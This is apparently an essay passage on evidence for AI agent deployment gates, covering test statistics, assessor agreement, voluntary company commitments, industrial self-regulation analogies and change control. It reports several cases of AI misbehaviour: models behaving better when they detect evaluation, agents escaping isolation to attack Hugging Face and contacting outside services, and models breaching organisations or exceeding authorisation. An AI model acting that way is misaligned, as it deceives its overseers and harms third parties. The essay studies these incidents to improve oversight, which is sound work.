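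Suppose the agent issues 10,000 refunds a day. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, ten are wrong every day, or about 3,650 a year. To show that the agent makes fewer than one wrong refund a day, the retailer needs 30,000 error-free trials, or three days of refunds. To show fewer than one a year, it needs about 11 million, or three years of refunds.

Computing costs may be manageable for a simple agent. Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 a run was for complex tasks on frontier models, but his own 7,605 experimental trials cost $227, or about 3 cents each. At that price, 3,000 trials cost about $90. Checking the answers would cost more. If a clerk needs five minutes to decide whether a refund was right, checking 3,000 trials takes 250 hours, and checking 30,000 takes 2,500.

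The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real requests. Running 50 invented requests 60 times each gives 3,000 trials, but they don't show how the agent would handle a situation the testers didn't think of. Fraudsters look for such situations, so a random sample of past customers represents them poorly.

A new model weakens all of this evidence. If the provider changes the model every 30 days and the retailer restarts its count each time, the retailer can collect at most 300,000 live refunds per version. Even if a clerk checked them all and found no mistakes, the retailer could conclude only that the error rate was below 1 in 100,000, or one wrong refund every ten days, and by then the provider would be replacing that version.

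Starting from zero after an update is probably too strict, since most of an agent's behaviour may stay the same, but somebody has to test whether it did. Bhardwaj calculates that about 100 trials per scenario can detect a 10-point drop in the success rate. At the same statistical error rates, detecting a rise in failures from 1 to 2 in 1,000 takes roughly 26,000 trials of each version. A quick retest would detect a large drop in the success rate but miss that smaller change, which would mean ten more wrong refunds a day for the retailer. The retailer could ask its provider to keep the old model available, but it would then miss the improvements in the new one.

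### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers faced this problem earlier with life-critical software. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot show that such software fails rarely enough. American aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. By the 3/n calculation, showing this would take three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or more than 340 years with a thousand test rigs running day and night.

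Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also rejected two shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from the decline in failures as programmers fix faults, but this still required too much testing. The other was to run several separately written programs and compare their answers. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 times and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in a million times. But confirming independence at such low failure rates would take more tests than anyone could run. The same problem arises if the retailer has a second AI model check the refund agent, because both models may rely on the same outdated policy page.

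Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims of reliability. Modest claims may be enough for refunds, since a large retailer can run 3,000 or even 30,000 trials. The argument against a numerical threshold is much stronger for the harms that frontier developers' gates address. A regulator might want the chance of a catastrophe to be below one in a million for each deployment, but no developer can run the three million realistic deployments needed to test that.

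### Whether assessors agree

A regulator could have assessors inspect how well a company built its agent instead of counting the agent's failures. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 30 public agent projects. Three AI judges read a selection of each project's code and documents, then rated it from 0 to 3 on each of 40 capabilities, such as limits on how long an agent can run. Fixed rules turned the ratings into a level from 0 to 7 stripes. The rules capped every project at two stripes because nobody ran the agents.

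When a new panel of judges read the same selection of files, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. In another comparison, the panel changed and, for most projects, so did the selection of files. Only 11 of 22 levels matched, no better than chance. When both panels rated a capability, they still gave the same rating 84% of the time. The mismatched levels came from capabilities that only one panel could rate, because a missing file can leave a requirement for the next level unproven. In the main assessment, for instance, some judges never saw the file that set an agent's step limit.

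A regulator could fix much of this by specifying which files every assessor must read. Deciding where to set the thresholds would be harder. Naik and colleagues used their own judgement, and their choices largely determined the levels. Lowering the required safety rating from 2 to 1 changed the levels of 13 of the 30 projects, while random changes to the scoring weights and related settings changed the level of at most one. The researchers also revised their rules after seeing results for these projects, so the levels might be less stable on new ones.

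All the reported judges came from one model family, which probably made them agree more than independent assessors would. Naik and colleagues haven't compared the judges with human experts or checked whether higher levels mean fewer failures. They advise against using the levels to approve an agent for deployment or to show legal compliance.

### Whether a score predicts failure

Bousetouane tested whether the ProofAgent Index predicts failures. He used twelve agent configurations, half of them with weak setups. For each one, he calculated the index from 25 test turns, then gave the agent a ten-turn exam with different traps. Eight configurations failed the exam and four passed.

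The 0.98 he reports for the index's ranking is an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failing configuration scores lower than a randomly chosen passing one, with ties counting as half. Eight failures and four passes make 32 pairs. The index ranked 31 correctly and tied on the other, which gives $31.5/32 = 0.98$.

That result came from an easy comparison. All six weak setups failed, and so did the weakest model with a strong setup, so almost any sensible score would have done well. The paper reports an AUC of only 0.80 for the behaviour score alone, as evidence that the other three dimensions add something. But in its table, every failing configuration scores about 52 or lower on behaviour and every passing one scores at least 96, so the behaviour score separates them perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. On these data, adding the other dimensions made the prediction slightly worse.

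The exam is also only ten turns long, so even an agent that made no mistakes could have a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. The same software generated the traps and scored both stages, so a blind spot in it would affect both the prediction and the outcome. The study shows that the index can predict results on more of ProofAgent's own tests, but whether it predicts failures with real patients or bank customers is still unknown.

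### Flawed tests and models that recognise them

Running more trials reduces the effect of luck but doesn't fix a flawed test. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy rose markedly on the clean tasks. Calibration improved too, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when a wrong answer key marks it as a failure.

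Such errors would matter more under a legal threshold. If the answer key is wrong for 10% of tasks, a perfect agent scores 90% and fails a rule that requires 95%, while an agent that has learned the wrong answers passes. A regulator could have people check every answer key and let companies challenge mistakes, but it would have to keep some tasks secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

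A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, distinguished them with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models did better on transcripts of agents than on chats. Developers have since released several generations of models, so current ones may well score higher.

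Test results can mislead if a model recognises the test and behaves differently in it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models were less likely to break rules covertly when they believed that someone was evaluating them. If a refund agent is more careful in tests than with customers, 3,000 clean trials put no upper bound on its failure rate in use, and running more of them would not help.

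Testers can make it harder for an agent to recognize a test by replaying real customers' requests instead of inventing them. They can also run the agent in shadow mode, where it decides live cases but only a human clerk's decisions take effect. After Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests, the EU took a similar step by adding emissions measurements on the road.

### Requiring a control instead of a score

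Supporters of legal gates can answer that a rule could require a control, such as a spending limit, or a process instead of a readiness score. Suppose the law makes the retailer's payment software refuse any refund above $100 and stop once the day's total reaches $300,000. The agent can then lose at most $300,000 a day, whatever its error rate. An inspector can try a refund of $100.01 and read the short piece of code that blocks it. The regulator still has to choose the two limits, but it can base them on how much loss is tolerable without estimating the error rate.

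Some evidence suggests that assessors agree more readily about controls. In AgentStripes, agreement that a project fell short (where 1 is perfect) was 0.82 for controls on consequential actions and 0.88 for the isolation of code that the agent runs, but only 0.25 for whether the agent reports its failures properly. Inspectors would still have to check the live system, because a company can write an approval step into its code and then switch it off in the settings.

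The spending limit works because the harm is money leaving the retailer. It doesn't protect a customer whose address the agent shows to someone else, though access restrictions could. It also doesn't help customers whose valid claims the agent refuses, and the daily limit could add to their number by blocking valid refunds late in the day. To find wrongful refusals, someone has to review a sample of decisions and count them, so the limit doesn't remove the need for measurement.

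Human review has a similar problem. *READY or Not* describes a test of 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patients' records, in which a review policy decided which answers went to a person. Two of the systems were 72.8% and 72.5% accurate on their own. To reach a target of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the second only 29.6%. A law requiring review of 30% of cases would have been enough only for the second. The retailer can't tell which kind of system it has without measuring how well the agent's confidence predicts its mistakes.

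Angelidis and colleagues propose a process in which the organisation using the agent sets the numerical thresholds. The organisation tests the agent on past cases, then runs it in shadow mode, and only then uses its output in normal work, with people checking it. A law could require these steps without setting a pass mark. The organisation could still launch a poor agent, but if it also had to publish the error counts, customers, insurers and courts could use them.

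For refunds, the weakness of readiness scores is a good reason to reject a law that relies on one, but a much weaker reason to reject every binding rule. A spending limit can contain the largest losses, and the regulator can set a threshold for errors in a random sample of live decisions. The error rate in that sample is easier to defend than a laboratory score because it measures what customers experience. But some customers will experience errors before the sample reveals them, which is tolerable when the error is an $8 refund but not when it could involve a biological weapon. Where a single failure is catastrophic, a rule has to rely on controls and on arguments about why they will work.

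### A study that would settle it

Naik and colleagues have proposed a study of their own scheme but haven't run it. They would freeze the rules before choosing new agents, use human experts and AI judges from at least two providers, and have people who don't know the levels measure the failures. Most of those failures would still come from staged faults and attacks, but they would add real incidents where companies hold the data.

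The most useful study for setting a legal threshold would follow agents in actual use. Researchers could recruit 100 retailers with refund agents and have three laboratories score each agent independently, using the same written procedure. Every agent would then work in shadow mode for six months, including those that failed, because a study limited to passing agents couldn't show whether the failing ones were worse. Auditors who hadn't seen the scores would check 3,000 randomly selected decisions per agent and count both wrongful refusals and overpayments. At five minutes each, the 300,000 checks would take 25,000 hours, or about a year's work for 13 people. The laboratories would also retest agents whose models changed, to see how long a score stays valid.

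If the laboratories agreed on whether nearly every agent passed, and the agents that passed made far fewer mistakes than those that failed, the main technical objection to a legal threshold for refund agents would be gone. If the scores predicted mistakes but the laboratories often disagreed, companies could still use the scores internally, but a regulator couldn't fairly fine a retailer over a score. If the laboratories agreed but the scores didn't predict mistakes, a legal threshold would be easy to enforce but wouldn't protect anyone.

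## Whether companies keep gates that nobody enforces

Nobody has run that study yet, so companies still decide for themselves when most agents are ready. The case for leaving the decision with them depends on companies applying their own gates even when a failed test costs them money. AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023, and researchers have begun to check whether they have kept them.

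### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included having people inside and outside the company try to make its models misbehave, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models can do. Nobody was assigned to monitor whether the companies kept them.

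Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They gave each company a point for every indicator that its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

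The 53% is best read as the share of the promises that an outsider could confirm, so companies didn't necessarily break the other 47%. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything, and a company with good defences against theft has reasons not to describe them. Some signatories mostly don't build models, so they had few weights to protect. The high scores are uncertain too, because they rely on the companies' own accounts, and a company may have earned points for things it would have done anyway. The unconfirmed share is still bad news for voluntary gates, since a company risks little by neglecting a promise that nobody can check.

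More recent promises are often hard to check. After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found many commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them. They also scored the frameworks against risk-management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall can't be explained by the field being new.

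The same problem affects thresholds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), frameworks often leave them implicit, so outsiders can infer a threshold only from what the company does, such as delaying a release. For example, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but outsiders could hardly catch it breaking this requirement because it decides what is sufficient.

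### What agent developers publish

Both studies looked at companies as a whole. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. All were general-purpose agents that anyone could obtain and use without engineering skills, and that either attracted wide public interest or came from a major company. Twelve were chat assistants with tools, five operated a browser or a whole device, and thirteen were platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

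The researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents from public documents, and a second researcher reviewed every entry. They gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but received substantive comments on only four of the agents. Eight of the fields concerned safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries.

| What the public could find | Agents out of 30 |
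|---|---|
| A reference to a safety framework | 15 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |

By contrast, only five agents had no documented security or compliance standard, such as SOC 2. Developers seem much more willing to show a certificate for their general controls than results for the agent itself.

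Developers also don't publish more safety evidence for more autonomous agents, as they would if they had to justify each tier in public. Staufer and colleagues used the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* to place browser agents at levels 4 and 5 and most ordinary chat assistants at levels 1 to 3. Yet safety information was missing from 60% of the fields for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, carries out a user's request without further approval. The researchers found no safety evaluation or third-party testing of Comet.

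The business platforms had the most gaps, at 66%, and the retailer would probably build its refund agent on one of them. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its agent platform, but published neither the method nor the results. As Staufer and colleagues point out, a platform provider can't foresee how each customer will use its agents, and the customer can't inspect the model underneath. The retailer would therefore have to produce most of the evidence for its gate itself.

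Staufer and colleagues recorded what companies disclose and ran no tests, and a developer may test its agent rigorously but publish nothing. They excluded information that concerned only the underlying model. They also excluded agents with a single purpose or for internal use, so their figures don't describe companies like the retailer. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about capabilities and little about safety. The selection rules changed between the editions, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure is improving.

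### A pledge withdrawn and a release withheld

Disclosures are only a rough guide to how companies behave. The events of 2026 are a more direct test, because companies had to decide whether to stop work that was very valuable to them.

Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause counts against the voluntary approach. The company published its new policy, so it didn't secretly break the old one. But a pledge to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and a company that can amend its pledge can do so before then. Anyone who had relied on the pledge, such as a customer or a legislator who thought it made a law unnecessary, had no way to hold Anthropic to it.

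OpenAI's conduct later in the year is better evidence for the view that companies do keep gates nobody enforces. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). That is close to what its framework prescribes for a Critical model. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

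A broader pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run bypassed a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and operation of its most capable models that involved tools. AP instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

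OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the clearest case of a company keeping to a voluntary gate. No law is known to have required the decision, and OpenAI risked losing business to rivals that kept releasing models. A simple model of competition, in which each developer releases as soon as it can, would not have predicted it.

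Even without its pledge, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The voluntary approach deserves some credit for these pauses, but not full credit. Most of them came after agents had already broken into other people's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided what their pauses covered and when to end them, and outsiders couldn't check that the work had stopped. The companies were also under legal pressure. Since January, California's SB 53 had required large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so OpenAI may have had a legal reason for the first pause in August. By September, senators were also negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models.

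The shelved release is harder to explain by legal pressure, because a tendency to exceed instructions is not one of the three categories in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI seems to have gone beyond its written thresholds, but it also had a commercial reason to, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its authority. The retailer would be just as keen to hold back an agent that overpaid refunds. A harder test would be an agent that pleases its buyer but harms somebody else, for example by wrongly refusing refunds to save the retailer money. OpenAI's actions in 2026 don't show how a company would treat such an agent.

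### Failures before any release

The incidents behind these pauses also raise the question of where to place a gate, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July were taking part in a cyber evaluation. In a brief independent investigation, METR (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

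Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, with the earliest breach in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident in September. In another 2026 case, an agent reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation.

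A gate placed only at release could not have prevented what happened in the evaluations or in OpenAI's September training run. Those agents already had tools and could reach outside systems, although their developers had meant to prevent that access. For Hugging Face, the effect was the same as if the agents had been deployed.

Stricter release gates might add to this danger. If a law requires more evidence before release, developers will run more tests on models that rarely refuse and have the best tools available. Unless the law also covers the conditions of testing, it could protect the public from released agents but expose it to more unreleased ones.

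The remedy is an earlier gate, which an agent must pass before it gets tools in a test or training run. It could require the developer to have people try to break the agent's isolation, monitor the run, rehearse stopping it and name someone with the authority to stop it. Inspectors can check much of this more easily than a readiness score, because an outside connection is either open or closed. A very capable agent might still find a route that they missed, so the monitoring would have to continue throughout the run.

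The retailer needs a small version of the same gate. Before a shadow-mode test begins, the retailer has to check that its agent's payment credential can't move money. If someone has mistakenly given the agent a working credential, the test will send real money to customers.

The incidents also show that a company may not know its gate has failed. OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Anthropic's earliest breach was in April, and its disclosure came more than three months after the start of that month. Even a company that means to keep its promise therefore needs some way of discovering that it hasn't.

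### The chemical industry's promise

AI is too young to show how voluntary rules perform over a decade, but the American chemical industry in the 1990s offers a rough comparison. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% in 1980. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

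The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The codes specified what companies had to manage but not how much they had to achieve. A code might require a company to keep reducing its waste but let it choose the amount. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. Outsiders didn't have to verify it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A retailer that sets its own threshold, runs the test itself and signs the release is in much the same position.

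King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner. American factories above a certain size must report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the researchers used these reports to study 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They then compared each plant's emissions with their estimate of what was normal for a plant of its size and type that year.

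The companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than others in the same line of business. After 1990 they also improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox are cautious about this second result because the difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for each company's or plant's fixed characteristics. That check was based on little data, since only the few that joined or left after the programme began could be used. They are more confident that Responsible Care didn't make its members improve faster.

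The industry as a whole did cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. The pace picked up after 1990, but mostly among non-members, possibly because the programme turned public attention towards companies that hadn't joined. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The study measured only toxic releases, so it would have missed any progress members made on accidents or worker safety.

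King and Lenox suggest that a promise of this kind can attract poor performers. If outsiders can't tell how well each member performs, a poor performer can join and get the same reputation as a good one without doing the work. Suppose every retailer could put a badge on its website saying that its agents had passed a readiness gate. A retailer with a threshold of 60% would gain the most from the badge, because its customers would otherwise have more reason to worry.

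By 2002 the association had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to an industry representative quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It later required outside verification of the management system too. The researchers' work played a direct role in improving the programme, according to a government report that one of the two cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. An industry can evidently repair a weak scheme, but the researchers could expose the weakness only because a law had required every large plant, member or not, to report its emissions.

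### The regulator behind the nuclear operators

The American nuclear industry is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. Its operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, and INPO sends teams of experienced people to review how each plant is run. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in the 1990s, concluded that it had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

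King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, explain that INPO did better than Responsible Care because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, backed it. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice INPO chose to show the commission its assessment of a plant. Both times the commission then inspected the plant, and once it ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored its peers could therefore lose the right to run its plant, even though INPO had no power to close it.

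The nuclear industry differed from AI in two other ways. It had far fewer companies, so each could watch the others, and regulation limited competition between them. An operator that closed a reactor for a month of repairs didn't have to fear losing its customers to a rival for good. Frontier developers are also few, but they compete hard. Retailers with refund agents are both numerous and competitive, so peer review would probably work worst for them.

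The evidence for INPO is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. All American operators belonged to the institute, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the commission was tightening its own rules in the same years. It is therefore difficult to separate the effect of the peer reviews from what the regulator would have achieved without them, though Rees may well be right about INPO's success.

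### What a legal duty to plan added

A natural experiment from the 1990s gives a better idea of what a legal requirement can add. Fourteen American states passed laws requiring factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce it. The laws left the method and size of the reduction to the factories, much like a law that required the retailer to run a gate but let it choose the threshold.

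Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those under these laws with those elsewhere. The plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases by more and were more likely to use fewer toxic chemicals in the first place. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, put the difference between these plants and similar facilities with no such duty at nearly 60,000 pounds.

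Coglianese and Nash argue that a company may not look for ways to use fewer chemicals until a law makes it write a plan, because looking takes time and managers may not expect to find enough savings to justify it. Once the law has forced them to look, they have every reason to adopt the improvements that pay for themselves. The retailer, if forced to look, might discover that wrongful refusals drive away customers worth far more than the refunds.

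If planning works by uncovering cheap improvements, its effect could fade once the company has made them, unless the law demands more. The size of the reduction doesn't show how long it lasted, so lawmakers should not assume it was permanent. Many participants at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe thought the largest environmental gains need big investments, which a duty to plan can't force a company to make.

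There is also some doubt about the data. A companion study of Massachusetts, summarised in EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (2004), found that up to 40% of the state's apparent decline in releases might come from the reporting thresholds. A plant that cuts its use of a chemical to just below the threshold no longer has to report it, so its remaining emissions are missing from the data. Bennear compared plants across many states, and the thresholds applied elsewhere too, so this doesn't mean that 40% of the effect she found is false. But companies will behave the same way under AI laws. If they had to report only wrong refunds above $50, an agent could make thousands of $49 mistakes and none would be reported.

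According to the EPA summary, planning duties are likely to cost less than other rules for the same reduction in risk when the regulated companies differ widely, the risk is hard to measure, a regulator would need a great deal of information to write detailed rules, and nobody is sure how large the risk is. All four conditions fit AI agents well. The main burden of planning duties is paperwork. One participant at the conference guessed that a federal rule on chemical accidents took up close to 100,000 hours of managers' time a year.

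### What the working programmes had in common

Coglianese and Nash report on other programmes that ask for more than a promise but impose no legal duty. More than 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary scheme that the EPA launched in 1998. Their environmental record had improved since 1992, but many of the improvements came before the launch, so the scheme accounts for little of the progress. Similarly, AI companies that score well on the White House commitments may have done much of the same without them.

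Pressure from customers worked somewhat better. In a survey of 3,200 factories, those whose customers had required them to adopt an environmental management system reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills than factories without one, but not on other measures. The factories were reporting their own progress, so the result needs some caution, but it supports the idea that large buyers could make agent vendors take a standard seriously. On the Charles River in Boston, a government campaign for cleaner water brought large improvements, and researchers attributed much of its success to the accompanying inspections and enforcement.

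In the more successful programmes, companies that neglected their commitments usually faced a penalty, such as a fine, a closed plant or a lost customer. King and Lenox add that whoever imposes the penalty must be both independent and well informed. An independent body without access to companies' results can't tell which ones to punish, and a trade association that knows the results may not want to punish its own members.

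Publishing gate results would be useful, but it might not be enough by itself. The public could read the emissions reports of Responsible Care's members throughout the 1990s, yet the members improved no faster than other companies. The plants in Bennear's study filed the same kind of reports whether or not they had to plan, so disclosure alone can't explain why those under a planning law did better. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies covered different industries and different kinds of companies.

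Parts of this arrangement applied to frontier developers by the end of 2026. SB 53 set penalties and the White House accord promised outside audits, but no single body could both see all of a developer's tests and act on what it saw. The retailer faces no outside review and no penalty unless a client, an insurer or a card network steps in.

### The missing record on AI

The largest gap in the evidence on AI is how often companies release a system after their tests raise serious doubts about it. The public knows that OpenAI shelved one release. If its tests raised serious doubts about only that release that year, the gate worked every time it was needed. If they raised serious doubts about ten and OpenAI released the other nine, the gate nearly always failed. Releases that companies quietly abandoned would count in their favour, but those are missing from the evidence too. A confidential register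 of every gate decision, including failed tests and the reasons for overriding them, would show how often frontier developers keep their gates.

Researchers also lack a common measure of harm. King and Lenox could compare companies because every large plant reported its emissions in the same units, and they doubted such a study would be possible in most other industries. Among companies that use agents, one retailer may count a wrongful refusal as an error while another counts it as a saving, and most publish neither figure.

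Even with better data, it would be hard to learn how much difference a legal requirement makes to what frontier developers do. There are only a few of them, and they sell the same models across the country, so a law in one large state affects what they do everywhere. Refund agents are easier to study. If one state required retailers to plan and test for wrongful refusals and overpayments while its neighbours didn't, researchers could compare stores on either side of the border, as Bennear compared factories. They would need counts of these errors, made the same way in both states, for several years before the law and long enough afterwards to see whether any improvement lasted.

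## What software change control shows about required approvals

Ordinary software has a long record of required approvals to study, which refund agents lack. Most large companies require someone to approve a change before it reaches the systems that customers use, and in some industries a law or contract requires this. Change control is the procedure they use to record, assess, approve, test and, if necessary, reverse these changes.

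### One change, from request to rollback

Suppose the retailer extends the deadline for refund requests from 30 to 60 days after delivery. A programmer would change one number in ordinary refund software, but with an agent, someone would edit a sentence in its instructions.

Both changes begin with a request that records what will change, why, and who is responsible. For the agent, the request has to identify the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and stored memory, because a change to any of them can alter its behaviour. Wang and Liu (2026) point out in a theoretical paper, *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, that one change may involve several of these at once.

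Next, someone assesses the risk. The programmer can search the code for every place that uses the number. Nobody can search the agent for every behavior the new sentence affects, and the sentence might also make it more lenient about warranty claims. Then a second person approves the change. That person can read the altered line of code and see what it does, but reading the new instruction gives only a rough idea of how the agent will respond. If the retailer is switching models, the reviewer has no readable difference to check.

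A programmer can test the ordinary software with one request on day 60 and another on day 61, and will get the same answers every time. The programmer has to test the agent repeatedly, and include requests that the change shouldn't affect.

The retailer then releases the new version, perhaps to a few customers first, and watches the results. If the results are bad, it rolls back to the old version. Rolling back the agent means restoring its whole earlier configuration, which is possible only if the provider still offers the old model. Neither rollback recovers refunds already paid.

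### Three routes for three kinds of change

IT departments don't give every change the same scrutiny. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, divides changes into three types:

- A standard change is familiar and low-risk. The organisation approves the procedure once, and staff can then repeat it without asking again.
- A normal change needs its own assessment and approval, usually from someone more senior if the risk is higher.
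- An emergency change, such as a fix for a flaw that attackers are already using, gets a faster approval, and staff complete some of the paperwork afterwards.

For the refund agent, adding this week's products to its catalogue could be a standard change. Adding a tool that issues store credit would be a normal change, and revoking the agent's payment credential during a fraud would be an emergency change.

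ITIL's types classify changes, whereas capability tiers classify agents. A read-only agent can undergo a serious change, such as getting permission to issue refunds, and an autonomous agent can undergo a trivial one. A rule based only on the agent's tier would miss the first change and waste effort on the second.

The emergency route should only reduce an agent's authority. Anyone on duty should be able to stop the refund agent, because stopping it by mistake only delays some refunds and gives the clerks more work. Restoring its authority can wait for a normal approval. On the standard route, a team in a hurry may label a risky change as standard, so someone outside the team should control the list of standard changes.

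### What surveys found about approval boards

Many companies send normal changes to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists who meet regularly to approve or reject proposals from other teams. In ordinary software, these boards are the closest equivalent to a deployment gate run by outsiders.

DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme now at Google, has surveyed software professionals about change approvals. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analysed more than 23,000 responses to DORA's surveys from 2014 to 2017. Respondents reported how long their changes took to reach users, how often they released software, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of their changes failed. They also reported how their changes were approved: by an outside body every time, by an outside body only for high-risk changes,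 by peer review, or not at all.

Teams that needed outside approval were slower on the first three measures, but their changes failed about as often as other teams', according to the passage quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. In 2019 DORA found that respondents who needed formal outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* says the data support the explanation that teams put more changes into each release when every release has to wait, and large releases are riskier. DORA also found that teams performed better when their members clearly understood the approval process, even if the company kept a traditional one.

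These results can't show that boards cause poor performance. The respondents volunteered and reported on their own teams, and a company may have created its board because its releases kept failing. The result on speed is also partly true by definition, because delivery time includes the days a change spends waiting for approval.

The lack of a correlation between approval boards and failure rates is also weaker evidence against boards than it seems. Suppose a fragile system would fail after 20% of changes, and a board cuts that to 10%. A sturdier system with no board also fails after 10%. A survey would find the same failure rate for both, even though the board prevents half of the first system's failures. A better study would randomly assign similar changes to a board or to peer review, which these surveys didn't do.

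Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes its finding that the boards that reviewed major changes approved over 90% of them, and that at some firms the board rejected none that year. A board that rejects nothing for a year is probably not stopping many bad changes, though a high approval rate could also mean that teams prepare more carefully when they expect a review.

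*The New Change Management*, by the research and advisory company Forrester, reports that effective change management correlates strongly with system availability, but sending every change to a board doesn't. This is also a correlation, but it suggests that companies should keep controlling changes and stop treating them all alike.

### Peer review, automated tests and staged release

DORA recommends peer review and automated tests for each change, with extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. Peer review can satisfy the common requirement that nobody approve their own work, and the reviewer usually knows the system better than a change approval board does.

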